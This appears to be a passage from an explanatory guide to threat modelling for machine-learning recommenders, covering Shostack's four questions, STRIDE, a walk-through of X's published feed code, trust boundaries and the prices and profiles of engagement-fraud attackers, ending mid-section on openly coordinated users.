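# Threat modelling for machine-learning recommendation systems

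## What is threat modelling, and how does a recommender work?

Threat modelling is the structured work of finding what can go wrong in a system and deciding what to deal with first. Engineers try to do it while they are designing or changing the system, because a flaw in a design takes much less work to fix than the same flaw in running code. A recommender is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue to show each person, such as the next video, the products on a shop's front page or the posts in a feed. It learns what to pick from people's past behaviour. Some of those people stand to gain from what it picks, so they have a reason to mislead it.

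### The four questions

Much threat modelling today follows four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) gives the fullest account of them and explains their wording.

Shostack starts with "What are we working on?" In his 2014 book the question was "What are you building?", as the extract in O'Reilly's *Getting Started* shows. He dropped "you" because it sounded like a consultant talking to a client, and "building" because it pushed teams to analyse the whole system, including finished parts, when they could really change only the part they were working on. He admits in a footnote that the narrower scope can miss threats that appear only when somebody looks at all the parts together. Recommenders probably have more of these threats than most systems, since one record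 of user behaviour feeds nearly every part.

The next question is "What can go wrong?" It is deliberately plain, so that executives and engineers can both answer it without first agreeing on what counts as a threat.

Shostack phrased the third question as "What are we going to do about it?" rather than "How are we going to fix it?" because fixing is only one option. A team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. His example is a company that decides not to collect pictures of IDs at sign-up, since it would have to guard them and would never use them again.

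The question "Did we do a good job?" was at first a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram, whether the team had found some threats, and whether it had filed the tickets. It later came to include whether the people who did the work would do it again.

Other groups adapt the list. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for people who write web standards, adds a question about who may use the system or be affected by it. This question suits recommenders because manipulating a ranking often harms customers or honest sellers, and the operator may not notice.

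### The basic terms, in a small shop

Suppose an online shop sells a few thousand tea and coffee products, some from outside sellers. A recommender fills a row on the front page called "For you".

An *asset* is something whose loss, corruption or disclosure would harm the operator, its users or others. The shop's order history and trained model are both assets. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists machine learning models and training data as examples, alongside credit card data. The order of products in the "For you" row is also an asset because somebody can corrupt it, though it is easy to forget because it can't be stolen.

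A *threat* is a way someone could harm an asset. For example, a kettle seller could open two hundred accounts and have them all click on his kettle so that it appears in other people's rows. A *vulnerability* is the weakness that makes this possible. Here, the shop gives a click from a minute-old account the same weight as a click from a customer of ten years. If the seller goes ahead, that is an *attack*. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), written for Microsoft's product teams, draws much the same distinctions but also counts accidents as threats.

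The *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker can put data into a system, get data out or change how it runs. This is close to the definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. The shop's attack surface includes the sign-up form, the page where sellers upload their products, and the script that retrains the model each night. It also includes every product page, because each visit adds a line to the shop's records, and the "For you" row, because anyone who studies the row can learn something about the model.

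A *trust boundary* is a point where data or control passes between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. There is one between a customer's browser and the shop's server, and another between a seller's product description and the catalogue. Microsoft advises treating data that crosses a trust boundary as potentially untrusted, and validating or blocking it. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, some learners got so stuck on the word "trust" that the new edition of Shostack's book uses just "boundary".

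*Risk* combines the likelihood of a threat with the harm it would do. NIST's *risk* entry uses the same two factors. Fake clicks on a kettle are quite likely, and they leave a few customers with a mediocre kettle. Theft of the whole order history is less likely but could put the shop out of business. It isn't obvious which to address first. W3C treats numerical scoring as optional and worth doing only where it helps with such decisions.

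To help answer "What can go wrong?", many teams use STRIDE, a checklist from the same 1999 article by Kohnfelder and Garg. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (denying something one did), information disclosure (leaking data to people who should not have it), denial of service (making the system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining rights beyond one's own). A team goes through a diagram of the system piece by piece and considers all six threats for each piece.

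### From a click to a recommendation

A recommender fills the "For you" row using what it has learned from the *interaction log*, the record of views, clicks, likes, purchases, blocks and reports. *OneMall* (2026) describes a typical method, used by the shopping recommender at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Every time the platform shows an item to a user, it produces one training sample, even if the user scrolls past. The sample contains facts about the user (the latest clicks and purchases), the item, and the two together, and a label records what the user did.

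The system learns *embeddings* from the log. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item, and similar users or items have embeddings that are close together.

*Retrieval*, the first stage of recommendation, cuts the catalogue to a short list of candidates. It has to be crude to be fast enough. *TGR* (2026), from Tencent's recommendation team, reports catalogues of tens to hundreds of millions of items and a time limit in the tens of milliseconds for each stage. The common solution is a two-tower model, in which one network turns the user into an embedding and another does the same for each item. The item embeddings don't depend on the user, so the system can compute them in advance. It then finds good matches with an approximate search, whose running time grows more slowly than the catalogue, as *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

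The *ranking model* scores the candidates so that the system can put them in order. Because the list is short, the model can process each candidate in more detail. OneMall's ranking stage uses facts about the user and the item together, such as the user's recent purchases that share a tag with the item. The two-tower design has to leave these facts out. The ranking stage also predicts several outcomes and merges the predictions into one score.

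*Filters* then remove unsuitable items. Tencent's pipeline has filters for safety, duplicates and business rules, and the tea shop might drop anything out of stock. Many systems also reorder the list at this point. *E2E-GRec* (2025) gives diversity, fairness and revenue as the usual aims.

*Display* matters because the customer sees an ordered list, and the value of each item depends on its position and its neighbours. The system logs what the customer does with the list and uses that data in the next round of *retraining*. This creates a *feedback loop*, in which recommendations shape the behaviour that trains the next model. For example, a kettle on the list gets clicks partly because it was displayed there.

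Large platforms are now merging some of these stages. *TGR* treats the sequence of retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and reranking as the industry's blueprint of the past decade, and describes models that generate a whole list in one go. *UniPinRec* (2026) covers a single model at Pinterest that does both retrieval and ranking. This changes the threat model less than one might expect. *UniPinRec* itself points out that separate retrieval and ranking models already learn from the same behaviour data, so a false entry in the log can reach both of them in either design. And Tencent still runs its new models behind the old filters. (X has published the code of its feed, which makes a full-size pipeline available for inspection.)

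### An example with two numbers

Real embeddings are long, and their individual numbers usually have no clear meaning. This simplified example uses two numbers with made-up meanings, where the first stands for tea and the second for coffee. Mira, a customer who mostly buys tea, has the embedding (0.9, 0.2).

*The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) describes the usual matching score as the inner product, or dot product, of the two embeddings. This calculation multiplies each number in one embedding by the number in the same position in the other, then adds the results.

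| Product | Embedding | Score for Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Clay teapot | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |
| Travel mug | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| Coffee grinder | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27 |

The teapot comes first. If the shop keeps only two candidates, it drops the grinder, and the ranking model never scores it. Getting an item past retrieval is therefore a goal in its own right for a seller.

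Suppose many accounts with tea-heavy histories start clicking on the grinder. At the next retraining, the grinder's first number rises to, say, 0.7, because the model is fitted to the log. The grinder's score for Mira becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is now higher than the teapot's, even though Mira did nothing and nobody touched her account. The score would be the same whether the clicks came from tea drinkers with a new hobby or from the grinder's manufacturer.

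### What makes a recommender unusual to secure

Microsoft's guidance gives "all authenticated users have benign intent" as one example of an assumption that a team should challenge. In a lot of ordinary software, a dishonest customer with a login can do limited damage because he can see only his own orders and change only his own address. In a recommender, anyone with an account supplies training data, and that data changes what other people see.

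A false preference is also a valid input. The standard defence at a trust boundary is to check what crosses it, and the kettle seller's clicks pass because each request is well formed, the account exists, and the account is allowed to click on a kettle. Kohnfelder and Garg describe tampering in terms of unauthorised changes to data, but the shop authorised the changes these clicks make. The clicks misrepresent the user's taste, which a format check can't detect. The shop can still look for patterns across accounts, such as two hundred newcomers who share a single interest, but this means guessing at intent and will sometimes reject honest customers.

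A threat model that involves some guessing is still better than none. *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist material from Twitter. Shostack doubts that his sketch gets the mechanics right, but his main point is that Tay had no data-quality process.

The other difficulty is that there is seldom a correct answer to check the output against. An accountant can show that a payroll program paid someone twice, but nobody can show that the grinder was the wrong thing to recommend to Mira. Researchers get round this by predicting behaviour. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026), for instance, defines the task as ranking items by how likely the user is to interact with each one next. But if the test data also contains the fake clicks, a model scores well for predicting them.

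Companies also run A/B tests, in which they give the new model to some users, keep the old one for others and compare business results. These results are closer to what operators care about, but they are averages. *TGR*, for example, reports a 0.60% rise in click-through rate as a success for one model after full launch. One kettle climbing a few places would probably not change such an average noticeably.

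### Attacks on a recommender, and harm without an attacker

Suppose the tea shop's model learns that certain customers buy on impulse late at night, and it starts filling their rows with expensive espresso machines. Some of them end up worse off, even though nobody attacked the recommender and it worked as designed. To prevent this kind of harm, the shop has to change what it optimises for. The kettle seller's two hundred accounts, by contrast, are an attack on the recommender, so the shop has to defend the path from the click to the model.

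Security writers make this distinction in slightly different ways. W3C separates threats to a system from threats that reach people through it. Shostack's diagrams separate threats to a machine learning system, such as theft of the model, from threats that come from it, such as a phishing email it writes. A single incident can involve both. In the kettle example, someone attacked the recommender, and the customer was harmed as a result.

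Some cases are borderline. In *Threat Modeling*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog announcing the second edition of his book, Shostack tells readers that buying it from Amazon helps him most, because Amazon's recommendation engines give sales a lot of weight. He is a seller explaining how to influence a recommender, but this isn't an attack, because the readers are real and want the book. If he had paid for a thousand purchases from fake accounts, that would have been an attack, even if those purchases looked much like real ones in Amazon's log. The discussion below covers attacks on the recommender, not the harm it can do when nobody is attacking it.

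## What is there to protect, and how does data flow through the system?

Before a team can ask what might go wrong with a recommender, it needs a list of the assets and a map of how data moves between them. The list is fairly short, but the map takes more work because data in a recommender flows in a loop and one click can end up in several places.

### The assets

Security engineers usually ask which of three properties an asset depends on. Confidentiality means the wrong people can't read it, integrity means nobody can change it improperly, and availability means it is there when needed. Most of a recommender's assets depend mainly on integrity. The harms in this table are again from the tea shop.

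| Asset | Property that matters most | A harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (who gets shown to whom) | Integrity | Fake clicks put a poor kettle in front of thousands of customers and push an honest seller's kettle out |
| Interaction log | Integrity | The next model learns invented tastes and keeps them after the shop closes the fake accounts |
| Item content | Integrity | A seller swaps the text and photos of a popular teapot for those of another product, which inherits the teapot's good record |
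| Embeddings and search index | Integrity | A grinder lands among the teas, and coffee drinkers never see it |
| Model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) | Integrity, then confidentiality | Someone replaces the file, and the shop serves a model that favours his products |
| Score weights and filters | Integrity | One edited number reorders every customer's row |
| Experiment results | Integrity | Fake accounts in the test group make a worse model look better, and the shop launches it |
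| Users' histories | Confidentiality | A leak lets an employer see that somebody has started buying pregnancy teas |

Exposure is at the top because it is a dishonest seller's ultimate goal, and most of the other rows are ways of getting it. Exposure also matters outside shops. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises research with nearly 5,000 users of the social network X, which suggests that turning on the algorithmic feed can make people's political views more conservative. The effect lasted after they went back to a chronological feed. The research did not involve an attack on X, but if the order of posts can shift political views, some people will spend money to influence that order.

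The interaction log and the users' histories are largely the same records, but they have separate rows because they need different protection. Encrypting the histories does not stop fake accounts from adding interactions to the training data.

Some of these assets are much harder to repair than others. If someone tampers with a checkpoint, the shop can restore yesterday's copy. A log with false entries has no clean copy, since they arrived mixed in with the real ones, and retraining on the same log brings the problem back. Availability is a smaller worry than in most software, because when the recommender is down, the shop can show its best-sellers for an hour and few customers will notice.

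### What X has published

X is the obvious system to map, because few companies let outsiders see the code of a recommender that large. Twitter, as X was then called, released ranking code in 2023, but key parameters, feature sets and model weights were missing or abstracted, according to NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*. On January 20, 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok language models, published the code of a newer system for the "For You" feed. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, says that version can be read but not run, because it lacks model weights and users have to join the retrieval and ranking scripts by hand.

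The May 15 update fixed this. The README (X, 2026) lists a single script that runs retrieval and then ranking, a small trained model to run it with, code for placing ads, and a service called Grox that classifies posts, for instance as spam. A much larger release followed on August 13. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* carries a report that the codebase grew by a factor of 10 to 15 and now included the weights used in the score. The updates have continued, and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* counts 211 files in one update from about the start of December.

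X still withholds a good deal. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists the live model's parameters and search indexes, the live retrieval server, the store of who follows whom, the ad auction, and the prompts that Grox uses. X also hid several severity cutoffs by setting them to 9.99. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations, to stop spammers from using them to evade the rules.

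The worst gap for a threat model, also on the anonymous guide's list, is how X builds each user's action history, because fake behaviour enters the system there. An outsider therefore has a good map of the system except for this entry point, which X's own staff could fill in.

How much the releases prove is also in doubt. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the January code "redacted" and was troubled that it gave people the sense they could audit X with it. Several Slashdot commenters objected that nobody outside X can confirm that it runs the code it publishes. Outside researchers trained and ran the scoring model themselves before the August release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker*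 (2026). This is good evidence that the code works, but weak evidence that X uses it to serve the feed. It also means that an attacker can build a surrogate model, a stand-in to practise on, with less guesswork than usual.

### One request, from start to finish

A data-flow diagram shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the data moving between them. The easiest way to make one is to follow a single request. The account below takes its structure from the May README and most of its later figures from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code. The walk-through is based on an AI-assisted reading of the repository, so it would be wise to check any of its figures against the code before relying on them.

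When Mira, the tea buyer from earlier, opens X, her app sends a request to Home Mixer, the service that coordinates all the others. Home Mixer loads her recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts she follows, in a step X calls query hydration. Since May, this step has also loaded her IP address, the topics she follows and a record of what X has already served her. In the January version, the model used the last 128 posts she had engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. One unusual evening could account for a good part of those posts.

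Home Mixer then requests candidate posts from several sources at once. The two main ones are Thunder and Phoenix. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts Mira follows. A stream of events updates it when posts are created or deleted. Phoenix, the machine-learning component, searches the rest of the platform with a two-tower model and returns the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot product with Mira's. Together, the sources supply a few thousand posts.

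Phoenix sometimes finds posts by people Mira already follows, so a separate step marks each candidate as in-network (from an account she follows) or out-of-network, according to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. The mark determines how strictly X treats the post later.

The next step, also called hydration, fetches each candidate's text and media, the author's name and verification status, and the length of any video. Ten filters then run one after another. They drop duplicates, old posts, Mira's own posts, posts she has already seen, posts with words she has muted, and posts from accounts she has blocked or muted.

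If Mira blocks someone, this filter always removes his posts from her feed, but not from anyone else's. The block is also a record of behaviour, and the ranking model learns from such records to predict how likely other people are to block him.

The surviving posts go to the other half of Phoenix, the ranking model. This is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, which X adapted from the published code of Grok-1. It takes in Mira's history and the surviving posts, and predicts the probability that she will like each post, reply to it, repost it, watch its video, block its author, report it and so on. The May README lists fifteen such actions, and the August code has about sixty predictions. A weighted sum of the predictions gives each post a single score.

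Several adjustments follow. In the August code, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, so that one person can't fill the feed. Posts from strangers keep 75%. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around slot 15 or 16, which gives newcomers a chance. (It also gives a chance to anyone who owns a lot of small accounts.)

Home Mixer picks the 50 best posts and sends them through the final filters, which remove deleted posts, spam and gore and keep only one branch of each conversation. Mira gets 35 posts, and the extra 15 allow for those the filters remove.

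The final checks are stricter for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, following an author removes 26 of these checks, because X would rather risk a false alarm on a stranger's post than hide something the viewer asked for. This is reasonable, but it makes a follow a kind of permission, since an account that persuades Mira to follow it skips 26 checks in her feed.

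The ad system can still rearrange posts after this so that ads appear only next to suitable ones. X also stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes. If Mira refreshes within that time, X may build her feed from those candidates instead of running the normal retrieval and ranking.

### The weighted score

The formula is short. For each action, multiply its weight by the predicted probability that this viewer will take it, then add everything up:

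score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

Actions that X wants have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The example below uses three actions and invented weights. Only the predicted chance of a block changes in the last column, from 0.002 to 0.004.

| Action | Weight | Probability | Contribution | With twice the block probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
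| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Block | −50 | 0.002 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Score | | | 0.05 | −0.05 |

A change of two in a thousand has moved the post's score from decent to bad. In X's August code, a post whose negative predictions outweigh its positive ones ranks below every post with a positive score, so Mira almost certainly won't see it.

The invented weights are fairly close to the real ones. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) gives the August weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −31.2 for a block. With those weights, the same post's score starts at about 0.013 and falls to −0.050. A report has a weight of −234, so a predicted 0.2% chance of a report lowers the score by 0.468, nearly as much as a certain like would add.

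*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, and that the formula doesn't count past likes or reports. The popular claim drawn from these figures, that one report cancels 468 likes, is therefore wrong. The negative weights are large partly because reports are rare, and without a big multiplier their tiny probabilities would barely affect the sum.

Part of the claim should still worry a defender. A crude model might predict, for every viewer, the rates it finds in the log. Out of 10,000 showings of the post in the table, 20 led to a block. Twenty extra fake blocks would double that rate, and offsetting them would take 1,000 extra likes, so in this model the weights would work as an exchange rate between actions. Phoenix is better because it predicts for each viewer separately, so blocks from accounts that have nothing in common with Mira may hardly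 affect her feed. How well this protects her depends on how easily an attacker can make his accounts resemble hers. The problem isn't purely theoretical, since a 2023 vulnerability entry for Twitter's older code describes coordinated blocks and reports against a target account.

### What the design changes for a defender

Two of X's design choices matter here, and the first is candidate isolation. A transformer uses an operation called attention to let one part of its input influence how it processes another. Phoenix has a mask that blocks attention between candidate posts, so it scores each post using Mira's history and the post itself, and the other posts in the batch don't affect the score.

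This prevents a spammer from raising his post's score by surrounding it with dull ones, or lowering a rival's score by adding posts that make it look worse. It also lets an analyst investigating a suspicious post that did well score it again on its own. With the same model and the same viewer history, the analyst should get the same number. Attackers with a surrogate model can likewise test each of their posts on its own.

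However, isolation applies only inside the model. There are still just 50 places, so a flood of high-scoring posts pushes others out. The August code also penalises candidates that are too similar to one another, so a spammer might be able to hurt a rival by posting near-copies of the rival's posts. A defender should therefore test the whole chain and not only Phoenix.

The other choice is to remove hand-made features, which are inputs that an engineer designs, such as an account's age or follower count. The old Twitter system had hundreds of them, according to helloai's *x just open sourced its algorithm*. X states that it has removed every one and that the transformer now learns what is relevant from people's engagement histories.

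Fewer features mean fewer data pipelines to guard, but the recommendations now depend entirely on the engagement history, the input outsiders can write to most easily. The defender also loses some controls. For example, an engineer who distrusts week-old accounts can no longer give account age more influence in the ranking, so she has to clean the engagement log before training or add a rule before or after the model.

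Code review also becomes less useful. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Elon Musk, who owns X, no longer needs programmers to write a political slant into the algorithm, because the model has learned from the data that anger keeps people on the platform. Likewise, if a manipulator's fake accounts have changed what the model learned, reviewers won't find a suspicious line of code.

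It is unclear how complete the removal is. The adjustments made after scoring still use many hand-set rules, and codepointer writes that Phoenix receives fresh engagement figures with each request, so a post might score differently at 500 likes than at 100. The May README mentions a step that fetches engagement counts but doesn't specify whether the model uses them. If it does, bought likes can affect a post's score within minutes; otherwise, they can do so only through a user's history or the next round of training.

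### Where the trust boundaries are

The request above crosses only some of the system's trust boundaries. The others are on the paths that produce the model and its settings. This table lists the main ones, each with a question that can't be answered through routine checks.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What the operator can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client events to log | Likes, replies, blocks, viewing time | Account, format, rate | Does the action express a real preference? |
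| Uploaded content to item store | Text, images, video | File type, size, known spam | Did the author write it for readers or for the model? |
| Log to training set | Events with labels | Volume, missing fields, patterns across accounts | Which rows are false? |
| Outside libraries and checkpoints to X's code | Software and model files | Version, signature, file hash | Was the supplier honest, and was the supplier's own system secure? |
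| Checkpoint to serving | A newly trained model | That it is the file training produced, and its test results | What does it do with inputs nobody tested? |
| Feed to viewer | An ordered list of posts | Who asks, and how often | What can the viewer work out from the order? |
| Staff to score weights | Numbers and switches | Who made the change and who approved it | Was the change a good idea, and for whom? |

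The boundary between the log and the training set is easy to miss because the same company owns both sides, but it is probably the best place for a second check. When a fake click arrives, the system has one event and a few milliseconds to judge it. By the time of retraining, it may have weeks of behaviour from the same account and can compare that with the behaviour of other accounts.

Code and models cross the boundary between X and outsiders in both directions. X's ranking model started from the Grok-1 code, and Slashdot quotes its head of product as saying that engineers will consider changes from outsiders. X also offers its small trained model as a download of about 3 GB. Anyone who loads a checkpoint is trusting the people who made it, because some file formats can run hidden code when loaded.

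The staff boundary gets less attention than it deserves. In the August release, the weights are plain constants in a configuration file, and anyone who can edit that file has more influence over exposure than any number of fake accounts. X changes these weights often. Mick records four changes to the weight for "not interested" between August and the start of December, from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 in the same period, so the "not interested" penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. An auditor who tracked only the "not interested" weight would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had grown relative to a like.

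### An account is not a preference

The first row of that table needs more explanation. When Mira logs in and likes a post, X can be fairly sure that the like came from someone who controls her account, but the login can't confirm that the like reflects her own preference. Perhaps she enjoyed the post, or perhaps a friend asked her to like it, somebody paid her, or her nephew was using her phone.

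A stronger login would solve only part of this problem. A second login code would stop a thief who has only a user's password, but not a person who is paid for likes, since he would willingly enter the code himself. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human would make two hundred fake accounts much more expensive, but it wouldn't stop two hundred real people from selling their clicks.

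A recommender treats a user's action as evidence of her taste, so her reasons for acting matter. They matter less to a bank, which should normally make a transfer once it has authenticated the customer who asked for it. For each client event, the recommender's team should therefore write two separate threats on its diagram, one for an event sent by the wrong person and one for a misleading event sent by the right person.

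### The feedback loop

Most diagrams show the feedback loop as a single arrow from the feed to the log. It deserves its own diagram because there are two loops, with different victims.

```
Fast:  feed → Mira acts → event → her action history → her next feed

Slow:  feed → Mira acts → event → log → training set
            → new checkpoint → everyone's later feeds
```

The fast loop needs no retraining, since Home Mixer loads Mira's recent history with each request. If somebody gets into her account and likes fifty posts about a cryptocurrency, her feed can change the same day. Other people's feeds aren't affected until the slow loop has run. The slow loop's effects are much harder to undo, because it produces a model that serves everyone.

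Both loops produce data only about posts that people saw, so a post with no exposure gets no likes or blocks. A small boost at the start can therefore matter more than a large one later, and a post that somebody has pushed out of the feed can't easily regain exposure.

For the same reason, a change in score doesn't produce a proportional change in audience. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by 2 to 4. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warns against reading this as 2 to 4 times the reach. The effect could be smaller or larger, and only the company could measure it, with an A/B test. A threat modeller estimating the harm from a manipulated score has the same problem.

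The loop can go wrong without an attacker. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026) describes a study led by Ziv Epstein of MIT and Michael Bernstein of Stanford. The team collected the feeds of 715 American X users recruited in September and October 2024, asked the users about their values, and used a language model to identify the values in the posts. Posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow matched their values to some extent, with a correlation of 0.302. For posts that the algorithm amplified, the correlation was −0.150, so the algorithm tended to promote what users disagreed with.

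The researchers blame replies. People mostly liked posts that fitted their values, but they often replied to posts that annoyed them. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but according to X's documentation, they carried up to 27 times the weight of a like. An angry reply therefore brought more posts like the one that provoked it. The correlations are modest, and the data is older than the code X has published since January 2026, so the figures shouldn't be applied to today's feed. The mechanism still belongs on the diagram, because someone who writes posts to anger strangers doesn't need fake accounts. The replies come from real people whose accounts pass every check.

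X has tried to weaken this loop. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded to the study by saying that the company had recently given predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him, but its writer doubts the claim based on his own feed. The August code only quadruples the reply weight, adding 15 to the normal 5 when two people follow each other.

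In the release at the start of December, Grok's spam check can label a post that fishes for replies. X says predicted replies then don't count towards the post's rank. Mick thinks this is probably live but can't confirm it, because the last switch isn't in the public code.

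## Who attacks recommenders, and what can each attacker do?

A team that plans only for the kettle seller with two hundred accounts will miss attackers who have other goals and other ways into the system. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues explain that researchers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capabilities, and suggest adding cost, since people attack only when they expect to gain more than they spend. For recommenders, it also helps to ask how much the attacker minds getting caught.

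The entries in this table are rough, and one person can fit several rows.

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Budget | If caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller or creator | More exposure for his own items | Ordinary accounts, item uploads | Trial and error, marketing tips | Tens to thousands of dollars | May lose the shop or channel he lives on |
| Rival | Less exposure for someone else | Ordinary accounts, the report button | Much the same | Much the same | Embarrassing, so he hides behind others |
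| Engagement vendor | A fee per click, view or comment | Thousands of accounts | Good, since he sees daily which accounts survive | Customers pay | Replaces the accounts |
| Royalty fraudster | Payouts for plays | Music uploads and listening accounts | Payout rules, rough detection limits | Must stay below the payouts | Loses the money, may face charges |
| Political or state operation | Votes or opinions | Fake accounts, paid influencers, real supporters | Anything from guesswork to expertise | A few thousand dollars to a state's resources | Tolerable if the message has already spread |
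| Data thief | Users' histories or a copy of the model | An account and a script that reads the feed | Often technical | Moderate | Operator can cut off access, so he keeps quiet |
| Insider | Money, revenge or politics | Logs, weights, training jobs | Excellent | Almost none needed | Dismissal, perhaps prosecution |
| Coordinated users | A change in what the system recommends | Their own accounts | Shared tips | Mostly time | Often they have nothing to hide |

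Sellers have a lot to lose if they are caught faking clicks, so many pay a vendor to take the risk. If the shop banned every seller whose products receive fake clicks, a rival could buy fake clicks for an honest seller to get her banned. The shop can therefore safely punish a seller only when it can show who paid for the clicks.

The royalty fraudster uploads tracks, has his own accounts play them, and collects a share of the streaming service's royalties. He doesn't necessarily want exposure. A hit would attract scrutiny, so he does better with a few plays on each of many tracks. The fake plays damage the recommender as a side effect, because the model learns from listeners who don't exist. A defence that looks only for items with suspicious jumps in popularity will probably miss him.

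Insiders need neither fake accounts nor much money, and some don't work for the operator. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), one respondent described a partner firm's employees who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with a model's training.

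### What fake engagement costs

Prices are the best public evidence of what an attacker can afford. A fake account usually starts with a phone number, because most platforms text a code to each new user. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of getting past this check on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The index uses listings from some of the largest vendors, who run banks of SIM cards.

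The average verification in the year to July 2025 cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. By platform, the global average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and $0.12 for Amazon.

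If verifying an account at the tea shop cost the same as at Amazon, the kettle seller would pay $24 for two hundred verifications, about the price of one kettle. At the average Japanese price, he would pay $986, which might deter him.

These prices cover verifying an account but don't guarantee that it will last. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, since platforms now recognise many virtual numbers. If the vendor charges for failures, an 8-cent attempt that works 21% of the time costs about 38 cents per successful verification.

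Other sellers offer accounts with some history. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler with fresh TikTok accounts, accounts with a thousand followers, and accounts marked as identity-verified. If the shop starts to distrust new accounts, the kettle seller can buy older ones at a higher price.

A buyer who doesn't want to run accounts himself can order engagement directly. *Cost of fake engagement on social media isn't the issue* (Davison, 2026) reports prices that the security company Surfshark published in August 2026.

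| 1,000 of these | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Views | $1.40 (TikTok) | $6.70 (YouTube) |
| Followers or subscribers | about $14 | $78 (YouTube) |
| Shares | $17 (YouTube) | $68 (TikTok) |
| Comments | $93 (YouTube) | $287 (Facebook) |

Surfshark sells security products and has a reason to make the problem look alarming, so its figures are worth checking against an academic source. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments, or roughly 11 cents per thousand views and 50 euros per thousand comments. Surfshark's prices for views are at least ten times as high. Both sources find that a comment costs much more than a view, and that finding is probably reliable.

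### Why a comment costs more than a view

In Davison's article, Tomas Stamulis, Surfshark's chief security officer, gives two reasons why fake comments cost more than fake views. First, a bot can produce a view without a trusted account, while a comment has to get past spam filters, which takes some original text and often a person to check it. Second, if the platform deletes the bots, the view count stays the same but their comments disappear, so the price of a comment includes the risk that the buyer will lose it.

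An operator can therefore rely more on signals that are expensive to fake, as X does when it weights replies above likes. But these signals can still be poor measures of what people want, as the angry replies on X showed. Honest users also comment far less often than they watch, so a model that ignored views would have very little data on most people.

A platform's rules also affect prices. WhatsApp and Telegram verifications cost $1.02 and $0.89 on average, several times the price of an X verification. Both apps tie accounts to phone numbers that other users can see, so a fake account posing as Romanian needs a Romanian number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The Cambridge team thinks influence operations drove up demand.

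The team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another country's election without most users noticing. Prices are therefore least informative about platforms where a recommender decides what people see. Someone may be preparing to manipulate a feed even if prices stay steady before an election.

### When users coordinate openly

Suppose two thousand fans of a small tea grower agree on a public forum to get her oolong into everybody's "For you" row. They like the tea and click from their own accounts. The shop's model receives a burst of clicks on one product, much like the burst the kettle seller bought.

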